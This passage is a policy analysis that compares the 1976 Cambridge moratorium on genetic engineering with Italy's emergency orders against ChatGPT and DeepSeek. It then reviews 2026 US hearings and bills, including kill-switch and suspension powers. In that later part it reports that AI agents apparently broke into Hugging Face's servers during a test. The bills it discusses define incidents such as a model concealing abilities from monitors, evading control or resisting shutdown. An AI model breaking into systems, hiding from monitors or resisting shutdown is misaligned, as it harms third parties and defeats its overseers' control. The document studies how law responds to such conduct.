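Officials can learn which facts matter by considering a second analogy that suggests a different remedy. Someone who compares the break-in to the Morris worm rather than to Chernobyl presumably thinks that better computer security would have prevented it. Officials could ask OpenAI to test that by running the agents again behind proper security.

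Finally, an official can check whether the people who use an analogy accept all of it. During four decades of competing to build nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union also signed treaties to limit them and eventually let each other's inspectors into missile bases. A senator who calls AI an arms race but rules out any agreement with China leaves out those treaties and inspections.

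## Two emergency measures compared: Cambridge in 1976 and Italy in 2023

Officials can use past emergency restrictions that were later lifted as a better guide than an analogy. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a three-month halt to the riskier kinds of genetic engineering at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), after hearing scientists argue on both sides. The researchers waited seven months for settled rules. In March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, acting alone and without a hearing, ordered OpenAI to stop handling the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, and Italian users got it back after about four weeks.

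### The scientists' own pause

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms, usually by inserting a gene into a bacterium, which then copies it. In the early 1970s some biologists worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group of leading researchers headed by Paul Berg of Stanford University agreed to postpone the experiments that worried them most and asked colleagues around the world to do the same. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, to write safety guidelines.

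In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. Some of the research's fiercest critics stayed away and sent an open letter. It objected that molecular biologists were making the decision themselves, and called for the public to be directly involved. The critics had a point, because most of the people estimating the danger wanted to do the experiments. But these people had also noticed the danger and stopped work when no law required it.

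The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, roughly an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest viruses. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines applied to scientists with federal funding but not to private companies.

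### The hearings at City Hall

Harvard wanted to build a $600,000 P3 laboratory, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Guideline Dilemma* (1978). Some of its biologists objected, and a local weekly ran an exposé. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, according to Cambridge Day, called a public hearing, which took place the day the NIH released its guidelines. In a press release quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, he warned of "a creation that slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator".

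The evening began with high-school students singing "This Land Is Your Land". In MIT's film of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci then tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", explaining that most people in the room, including him, don't understand their abbreviations. The request was sensible, since councillors needed to know the difference between P3 and P4 to judge what Harvard was asking for.

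Among the witnesses, Mark Ptashne of Harvard and Maxine Singer of the NIH defended the research, while Ruth Hubbard of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT were among its critics. King feared that altered infectious organisms could escape. He told the councillors that an official protector who saw "absolutely no danger" was "the last person that I am willing to trust" with his health, according to GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). This argument was effective because councillors could weigh it without knowing any biology. But a confident expert can still be right, and the argument didn't address how dangerous the bacteria were.

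Between the two hearings, Berg wrote to the council because he felt obliged to comment as a pioneer of the method and one of the first to express concern about it. Berg (1976) told the councillors that few scientists anywhere denied that the research would revolutionise basic biology. He was a good witness on this because he had already shown that he would delay his own work for safety.

On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published at the time by a group of scientists critical of the research. Later accounts often describe it instead as a halt to all recombinant DNA research. "Good faith" suggests that the council was relying on the universities to cooperate, so the moratorium may have been less binding than most emergency measures. The council later extended it for another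 three months.

### A board of citizens

The council also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and let the city manager, James Sullivan, choose its members. He explained his choice in a memo of 6 August, City of Cambridge (1976). Some people had advised him to combine supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of biologists and geneticists. Sullivan replied that the city faced the question only because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views.

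He therefore picked residents from different backgrounds, including a nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital's board of directors, a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. He named the city's health commissioner as chair. Several members knew a good deal about medicine, though none did this kind of research and people often call it a lay board.

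Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research in Cambridge could harm public health. Members didn't have to decide whether people should alter living things at all, the question Vellucci had raised with his talk of Frankenstein. They could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, examine laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' safety committees. Sullivan also asked both universities to let the health commissioner attend those committees' meetings and to send him the minutes.

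The board's members met twice a week for four months and heard from both sides, much like a jury, Cambridge Day reported. Such a group can call a witness back and check one expert's answer with another, which the council could do little of in front of an overflowing hall. David Clem, one of the councillors, told GBH News that the board took the issue away from Vellucci and others who were grandstanding and "neutralized it by slowing things down".

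In December the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under conditions. Its members had concluded that neither the risks nor the benefits were properly known, according to *One city's concern*, a 1977 newspaper report. Allowing the research under suitable conditions, rather than simply permitting or banning it, could reduce the harm from an accident and let the city find out more while the work went on.

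The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reports that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board. Wald, who opposed the research, said its members had done a highly successful job of educating themselves. His praise is better evidence of the board's fairness than Meselson's because Wald's side lost.

### The ordinance and its critics

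The council turned the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci proposed an amendment to ban the research completely, but it failed. He then voted for the ordinance, which passed 9–0.

Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including private companies, and added local conditions. Scientists doing P3 experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, and the council banned more hazardous experiments. Laboratories had to train their staff, test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect any that survived in workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the community, and a new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a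 fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

Clem later played this down, saying that the council had only ruled out germ warfare research and extended the federal standards to privately funded research. Those were probably the most important changes, but he left out the inspections and the health monitoring. City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the rules, still required all recombinant DNA work in the city to follow the federal guidelines.

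Some critics thought the city had overreacted. Within a few years, researchers had evidence that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium couldn't colonise healthy human intestines, and some of those who had been worried came to think their fears were exaggerated. This evidence counts against the dramatic warnings of 1976 more than against the moratorium, because the council didn't have it at the time and Harvard had not yet built its laboratory. King still wishes the rules had been stronger and suspects that the scientists who testified against regulation hoped to get rich, but he calls the rules a step forward for public health.

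Others feared that regulation would drive science away, yet Cambridge became a world centre of biotechnology. Clem gives the ordinance much of the credit, as does Phillip Sharp, who watched the first hearing and later co-founded the drug company Biogen. Sharp says the ordinance removed a lot of uncertainty because companies could see exactly what they had to do. This is plausible, because Congress considered 16 bills on the subject in those years and passed none, so companies elsewhere had no such assurance. But both men profited from the boom, Clem as a property developer, and a city with Harvard and MIT might have attracted the industry under almost any rules. Still, Cambridge's history shows that a temporary halt need not ruin a place's chances in a new technology.

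### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen other customers' names, email addresses and partial credit card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the fault from the press and opened an investigation, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

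Ten days after the fault, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority temporarily or permanently limit the processing of personal data, or ban it. OpenAI had to comply as soon as it received the order or face a fine or criminal prosecution. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

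The Garante's four-member board normally makes such decisions. In cases too urgent for the board to meet in time, the president can act alone, but the decision lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next available meeting, within 30 days. In the text of the order, Garante Privacy (2023), Stanzione cited media reports and a check by the authority, and gave four reasons:

- OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data it had collected.
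- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the whole board by video two days later. The board ratified the order on 8 April. On 11 April it set out nine measures in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It gave OpenAI until 30 April to carry out the first seven and promised to suspend the ban once that was done. The company had to publish a clear notice about training and give people in Italy ways to object to the use of their data and to have false information corrected or erased. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and rely instead on their consent or on its "legitimate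 interest", a separate ground in the GDPR. It also had to ask users their age.

The other two measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had to plan a proper age-verification system and run a campaign in the Italian media to tell people that it had probably used their data.

On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the first seven conditions. The Garante allowed the service to return, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. The company had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis, and it offered the new objection form to users throughout Europe.

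### Was the ban urgent, and did it work?

Carlo Blengino, in a message to an Italian mailing list on 2 April quoted by Benedetto (2023), was perplexed that Stanzione had signed the order alone without saying what made it so urgent. In a reply, Antonio (2023) suggested that the reason was probably the leak of 20 March, since the Garante had mentioned it in its press release. That may well be right, but Stanzione didn't mention the leak in the order itself, and the problems he did mention had existed since OpenAI released ChatGPT four months earlier. The board also met OpenAI's managers within a week, so it might have been able to meet a few days sooner to decide on the ban.

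Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, defended the order as a timely halt. The best argument for this view is that OpenAI rewrote its privacy notice and built new tools within a month, after Italians had gone without both since November. A letter might eventually have had the same effect, but the company had little reason to hurry while it was gaining users.

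The ban addressed some of the problems poorly, though. Blocking users in Italy didn't help Italians whose data OpenAI had already used to train its models, because ChatGPT could still answer questions about them in France or Germany. By 28 April, OpenAI still had no way to correct false information. It told the Garante that it was researching the problem and that people could send in requests in the meantime. The age check relied on the date of birth a user typed in, so a 12-year-old could pass it by lying. When ChatGPT returned, OpenAI explained its use of personal data better and made it easier to object to, but the service was hardly safer for children and no more accurate.

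### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante kept investigating after it lifted the ban. It was unhappy with the information campaign. It had required OpenAI to agree the content with it beforehand, but OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and notices in two newspapers without doing so. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million. It found, among other violations, that OpenAI had not reported the leak to it and had trained its models without first establishing a legal basis.

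OpenAI appealed, arguing that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company whose data processing affects several EU countries answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante replied that it still had jurisdiction over any violations completed before that date.

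On 18 March 2026 the judge in Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled OpenAI's fine. The judge held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland as soon as the subsidiary was recognised, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. The judge added that jurisdiction can't depend on whether a violation is finished or continuing, since a court would then have to examine the merits to determine which authority had jurisdiction.

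The court didn't rule on the 2023 ban or on whether OpenAI had broken the law. It noted that the GDPR lets national authorities take provisional measures in urgent cases. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the accusations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). Three years after the ban, no court had decided whether Stanzione's main legal complaint, about training data, was correct. The Garante had acted within days in the emergency but then took 19 months over the fine. It would have kept the case if it had reached a final decision before 15 February 2024, more than ten months after the ban.

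### The order against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante used the same article of the GDPR against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that people had downloaded millions of times within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* (2025) explains that a consumer group, Altroconsumo, had complained about the chatbot. On 28 January the Garante gave the two companies behind the service 20 days to answer its questions. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had withdrawn the app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR.

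The board rejected that argument because it found that registered users in Italy could still use the website. On 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). It objected, for example, that the companies stored the data in China without the safeguards EU law requires and published their privacy policy only in English.

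All four members took part this time, one day after the companies replied, which makes it harder to believe that the board couldn't have met in March 2023. But this order also shows signs of haste. The members called the restriction "definitive" even though they imposed it only until they had completed their investigation, and they cited a version of the privacy policy dated 5 December 2025, ten months after the order.

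The Garante gave DeepSeek no list of conditions for returning. It could negotiate with OpenAI because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, but DeepSeek's owners denied that they were in the Italian market. The annulment of OpenAI's fine doesn't weaken the order against DeepSeek much, since DeepSeek had no recognised base in the EU and so there was no lead authority to take the case.

### How the measures compare

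| | Cambridge, 1976 | ChatGPT, 2023 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Council vote that relied on good faith, later an ordinance | Existing privacy law | Existing privacy law |
| Expert agreement | Scientists publicly divided | No public hearing | No public hearing |
| Who bore the cost | Researchers at two universities | OpenAI and its Italian users | The companies and their Italian users |
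| End date | Three months, extended by three | None after ratification | None |
| Route back | Review board, then permanent rules | Seven conditions | None set out |

The Garante was faster mainly because it already had a suitable law. It could restrict a company on another continent with one signature, years before the EU AI Act gave the Commission powers over AI models. But it had to describe the danger as a misuse of personal data. If Stanzione had feared that ChatGPT would help someone build a weapon, this article would have given him no grounds to act. The Cambridge council could consider any danger to residents' health, but it had no existing rules for this one and took seven months to write them.

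Italian users lost a service that many of them wanted, and they were also the people the Garante was trying to protect. In Cambridge, the restrictions burdened a few researchers, while any benefit went to the neighbours. A council can impose restrictions like that more easily, which may be a reason to distrust such votes. However, the researchers could continue lower-risk work, whereas Stanzione cut off the whole service.

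The moratorium had an end date and the ban on ChatGPT had conditions, and each suited its problem. OpenAI could shorten the ban by publishing a notice and building some forms, so it had a reason to work quickly. Harvard had no similar way to shorten the moratorium, because nobody knew what would make the new organisms safe. The city needed time to find out, and the council had to vote again to extend the moratorium.

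### What testimony added in Cambridge

The testimony of June and July 1976 didn't settle the scientific question, and one switched vote would have defeated the moratorium. The councillors did learn that qualified scientists disagreed, and Sullivan gave that disagreement as his reason for not leaving the matter to scientists.

The board's months of questioning probably shaped the final rules more than the hearings did. But the core of the ordinance was a set of federal guidelines that the NIH had released on the day of the first hearing, and the council could have adopted them that summer without a board. The ordinance would then have lacked the extra tests, the health monitoring, the community members and perhaps the rule for private companies. Nobody knows how much illness these additions prevented, if any.

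Acceptance is easier to see. The Cambridge council split 5–4 over a temporary halt but later voted 9–0 for permanent rules, and scientists on both sides respected the process. OpenAI fought the Garante's fine and won. The comparison is a little unfair to the Garante, because Cambridge didn't fine anyone and Harvard was able to do its research. But Vellucci voted for the ordinance even though he didn't get the ban he wanted.

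A public hearing would have added little to some of the Italian findings, since anyone could see from OpenAI's website that the notice was missing. It would have been more useful on false information. Any specialist in language models could have told the Garante that no developer knew how to stop a chatbot from making things up about people, and that OpenAI would not manage it by the end of April. Lawyers could have argued over whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for training, a question that the Garante left to OpenAI in the short term. The Garante could have heard them without delaying the ban. Cambridge's board questioned its experts while the moratorium was in force, and the Garante had four weeks to do the same. In its order of 11 April, the only meetings with outsiders that it recorded were with OpenAI's managers.

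## What the 2026 sessions led to

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law based on any of the year's sessions on AI. The American government did impose one emergency measure on an AI developer, much like Italy's order against ChatGPT. It did so in June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, without holding a hearing first.

| Session | Trigger | Experts heard | Measure sought | Result by early December |
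|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury and Federal Reserve meeting, April | Anthropic's Mythos model | Anthropic had briefed officials | Stronger defences at banks | Warning only |
| House Oversight roundtable, 16 April | Worry about AI, including Mythos | Executives, academics and business users | None in particular | None |
| Sanders's briefing, 16 September | Coxon's resignation | Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra | A pause in advanced AI | Bill introduced a week later, still in committee |
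| UN Security Council, 23 September | Debate over control of AI | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face | Common testing standards | United States rejected global controls |
| White House lunch, 29 September | Calls for a slowdown | Heads of AI companies | Guardrails acceptable to industry | Voluntary accord |
| Senate "Rogue AI" hearing, 30 September | Break-in at Hugging Face | Two evaluators, a forecaster, a law professor and a security specialist | Liability for developers | No law |
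| New York City Council, 5 October | Warnings from AI company staff | Companies, former employees and city officials | Disclosure, outside approval and rewards for whistleblowers | Bills under consideration in October |
| EU scientific panel, 9 October | Incidents involving agents | Panel members | Facts about escapes | Binding requests for information |

### The June restriction

In June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, senior officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" didn't justify withdrawing them. The administration then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic couldn't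 identify foreign users in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls completely. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak.

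The government had moved quickly, and a developer had fixed a specific flaw. But officials acted on a tip that outsiders couldn't assess, and they negotiated the terms for lifting the controls in private, whereas Italy's Garante published its conditions within two weeks. Legion LegalTech, a firm with developers in Canada, sued. Four House members from both parties asked what law had allowed the controls. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI plan, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had its own complaint about a White House request to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models.

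### What officials would have to prove

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wrote the best-known proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. They would have to keep the ability to shut those systems down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown, or something milder, after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

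- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Only one of these requires anyone to be harmed, so the threshold looks low. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to comply in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

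The power is narrower than its supporters suggest, though. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes authority over a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident that has already happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the bill might not have covered that incident, even though it made kill switches popular. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown would surely argue about those words in court.

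The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), written by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", without waiting for an incident. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The act defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", so the secretary would have to decide how near a risk must be to qualify.

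A provisional order under the Frontier Act could last 45 days, and in the most urgent cases the secretary could issue it without warning. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill combines an end date, like that of Cambridge's moratorium, with conditions for lifting the order, which were later added to Italy's ban.

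Because the Frontier Act covers development and internal use, the secretary could have applied it to models that OpenAI was still testing. The break-in did far less than $1 billion of damage, but the legal test concerns risk, so experts would have had to show that another attack could do that much. METR's account of how the agents cooperated would have been useful evidence, much more so than Jacob Coxon's report of what colleagues feared, because the secretary would need facts about a particular model.

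Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October, with similar thresholds but weaker enforcement power. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department could only ask a federal court to block a model, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law firm Baker Botts adds in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no other federal agency could suspend a model. The firm correctly points out that no disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale, but the test in the draft, as in the Frontier Act, is what a model is likely to do next.

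Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would spare officials such judgements by covering any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, which is a tenth of the Frontier Act's. Companies could not train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or quickly fill them with people who would write weak rules.

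The permanent ban depends on a much vaguer test. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Some models already on sale might meet the first half of that definition. According to The Standard, the version they later introduced covers AI that surpasses people in most fields, which is stricter but still hard to measure. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

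Senate majority leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had not published their bill by the end of September. In mid-September they were debating a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and whether to let the commerce secretary request proof of those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Experts could testify about a duty of care more confidently than about extinction, because they would only need to say what a careful developer does. However, if the whole industry is careless, a court may accept a low standard as reasonable. Cruz described the bill as dealing with biological or nuclear threats, which might leave out loss of control.

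The New York City Council was considering narrower rules, Izaguirre reported on the day of its hearing. Companies would have to disclose information about their AI tools, a third party would have to approve AI systems in the city, and whistleblowers would receive part of any fines for violations. Requiring approval before use is stricter than anything in the Kill Switch Act. But a city can't inspect a model while a company trains it in another state, and training was the stage that worried Coxon most.

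### What is already in place

Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard. In early June, Trump ordered a voluntary security review, under which developers are asked to submit advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". The government can still put considerable pressure on developers without requiring licences. OpenAI hadn't planned to restrict GPT-5.6 but did so when the White House asked, two weeks after officials had shown Anthropic what could happen if a company refused.

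The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is also voluntary, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The agreement could make more information available if the companies carry it out.

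In October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents, including limiting the agents' network access and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach. These practices address what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than most of the bills do. The same month, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the end of January 2027.

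The Federal Trade Commission could go further because it already enforces consumer protection law. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the security incidents and their safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. House Democrats had wanted such evidence since August. But the commission is investigating whether companies misled or mistreated consumers, so it may not establish whether people can control the models.

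California has gone furthest in turning voluntary AI auditing into a regulated profession. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These laws should help officials decide whose technical judgement to trust, but they don't give California the power to shut down AI systems.

On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency, but the phrase has no legal effect when a senator uses it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the president can make the declaration, and he had called the warnings a hoax. The president must also name the existing laws he intends to use, each of which has its own conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use most often, applies to threats that come wholly or largely from outside the United States,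 so it would be a poor fit for agents that an American company ran on its own computers. Congress could also pass a law giving officials new powers without calling anything an emergency.

### What the dates show

Sponsors had prepared most of these measures before the September sessions. The published draft of the Kill Switch Act is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) accurately presented the bill as coming in the days after OpenAI's disclosure, but this makes the intrusion look like the bill's cause. The early drafting may explain why the bill exempts structured tests, since few people in Washington had yet seen how badly such a test could go wrong.

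The Frontier Act developed from a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. The draft already included independent audits and penalties of up to $1 million a day. The emergency power in the July version may be a response more to the export controls on Anthropic than to rogue agents. Trahan had complained in June that officials were deciding who could use a model with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Frontier Act would require notice, written findings and expiry dates, and would bar any other federal official from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

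Thune told Reuters in July that his bill would address catastrophic risks, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. He and Klobuchar had introduced an earlier version in 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Mark Warner proposed pre-release testing by the National Security Agency before OpenAI's disclosure. By September 2025, a year before his hearing, Josh Hawley had introduced a bill for mandatory federal testing, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

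On 3 September, five days before Coxon's resignation, Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders introduced the bill a week after his private briefing, so Geoffrey Hinton and the other guests could have influenced some details or won it supporters, but they can't have given him the idea.

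It is less clear whether Coxon's post influenced California's two laws, because Newsom signed them the next day. Lawmakers had almost certainly passed both before then, since the state constitution requires the legislature to finish nearly all its bills by 31 August in even-numbered years. The warning might have encouraged Newsom to sign sooner or to make more of the occasion, though his office had probably planned the signing already.

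The experts may have had more influence over who supported existing ideas. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in early October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" and partly endorsed the Frontier Act. His support mattered more than another letter from the minority because he could bring a bill before the committee. It came after the Senate hearing, the White House lunch and several new incidents, and nobody can tell which was decisive.

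The best evidence that warnings affected a bill's content comes from Trahan's later changes to the Frontier Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones with little human involvement. Coxon, Amodei, Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo had all warned about this in September. It had hardly featured in the debate over the Hugging Face incident, so the incident alone doesn't explain the addition. Still, Trahan could have learned about the subject from newspapers or company essays even without the sessions.

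### Why Washington didn't act

Party control explains part of the result. Republicans controlled both chambers, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two safety bills quickly. But the Republicans Hawley, Moran, Obernolte and Guthrie supported some form of regulation, and the Democrats disagreed among themselves. Many Democrats rejected the Frontier Act because it would override state safety laws. Hashim and Irwin report that Democratic leaders also resented Trahan for proposing it without them.

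The election also made a quick law less likely. The House met for only part of one week between its summer recess and the midterms, after Mike Johnson refused to call a special session. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that sources saw the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill as the only one with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within a week. Nineteen days later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senate Democrats expected to have more votes in January, so they had little reason to accept a compromise in October. Some also feared that Republicans would push through a weak law in the weeks after the election.

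Competition with China is usually an argument against restricting AI, but in November it became an argument for restricting chip exports. Members of both parties pressed for stricter limits in the annual defence bill after Jensen Huang of Nvidia acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Johnson, who had said in September that Congress was less qualified than the companies to understand AI, supported adding the restrictions, as did Hakeem Jeffries. Chips have been under export controls for years, so legislators knew what a new rule would look like. They could also restrict chip exports without slowing American AI developers.

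The scandal also led Huang to testify before a Senate committee on 3 December. He had refused Elizabeth Warren's invitation to appear before the same committee in June. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he did little to reassure legislators.

Lobbying is harder to weigh because so much of it is private. Anthropic took part directly by drafting legislation, which went to a small number of congressional offices and would have replaced some state safety laws, including California's transparency law for frontier models. After Politico obtained the draft, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it could make dangerous models harder to suspend than they are under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to change the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Critics could win those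 concessions only because someone had leaked the draft. Companies didn't all want the same law, though, so their influence may have slowed agreement without anyone intending to block it.

The lack of a suitable legal power seems to best explain the difference between Washington and Brussels. The European Commission could send binding questions because an existing law allowed it. In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop use of Anthropic's models within days. The cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies in June to fix the most dangerous software flaws within 72 hours, partly because AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. In each case, officials already had authority over the people they were instructing.

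A legal power isn't enough if nobody is willing to use it. The administration restricted Anthropic in June but was praising self-policing in September. Export controls would have done little about OpenAI's July agents anyway, because such controls limit who can use a model, and OpenAI was running the agents itself. A kill-switch law might have covered those agents, depending on how a court read its testing exemption, but Trump's appointee would still have had to decide to use it.

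### The dispute over hurried law

People who want Congress to take its time can point to mistakes in the bills. The Kill Switch Act might exempt the kind of incident its supporters want to stop. Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks, even though the wording could determine who goes to prison. They can also point to the June restriction, which officials imposed in a hurry. It cut off lawful users, may have demanded the impossible, and left even sympathetic experts unsure of the rules. Brad Carson, who runs a group that supports AI regulation, warned that such improvised action could both let dangerous technology through and weaken the American lead.

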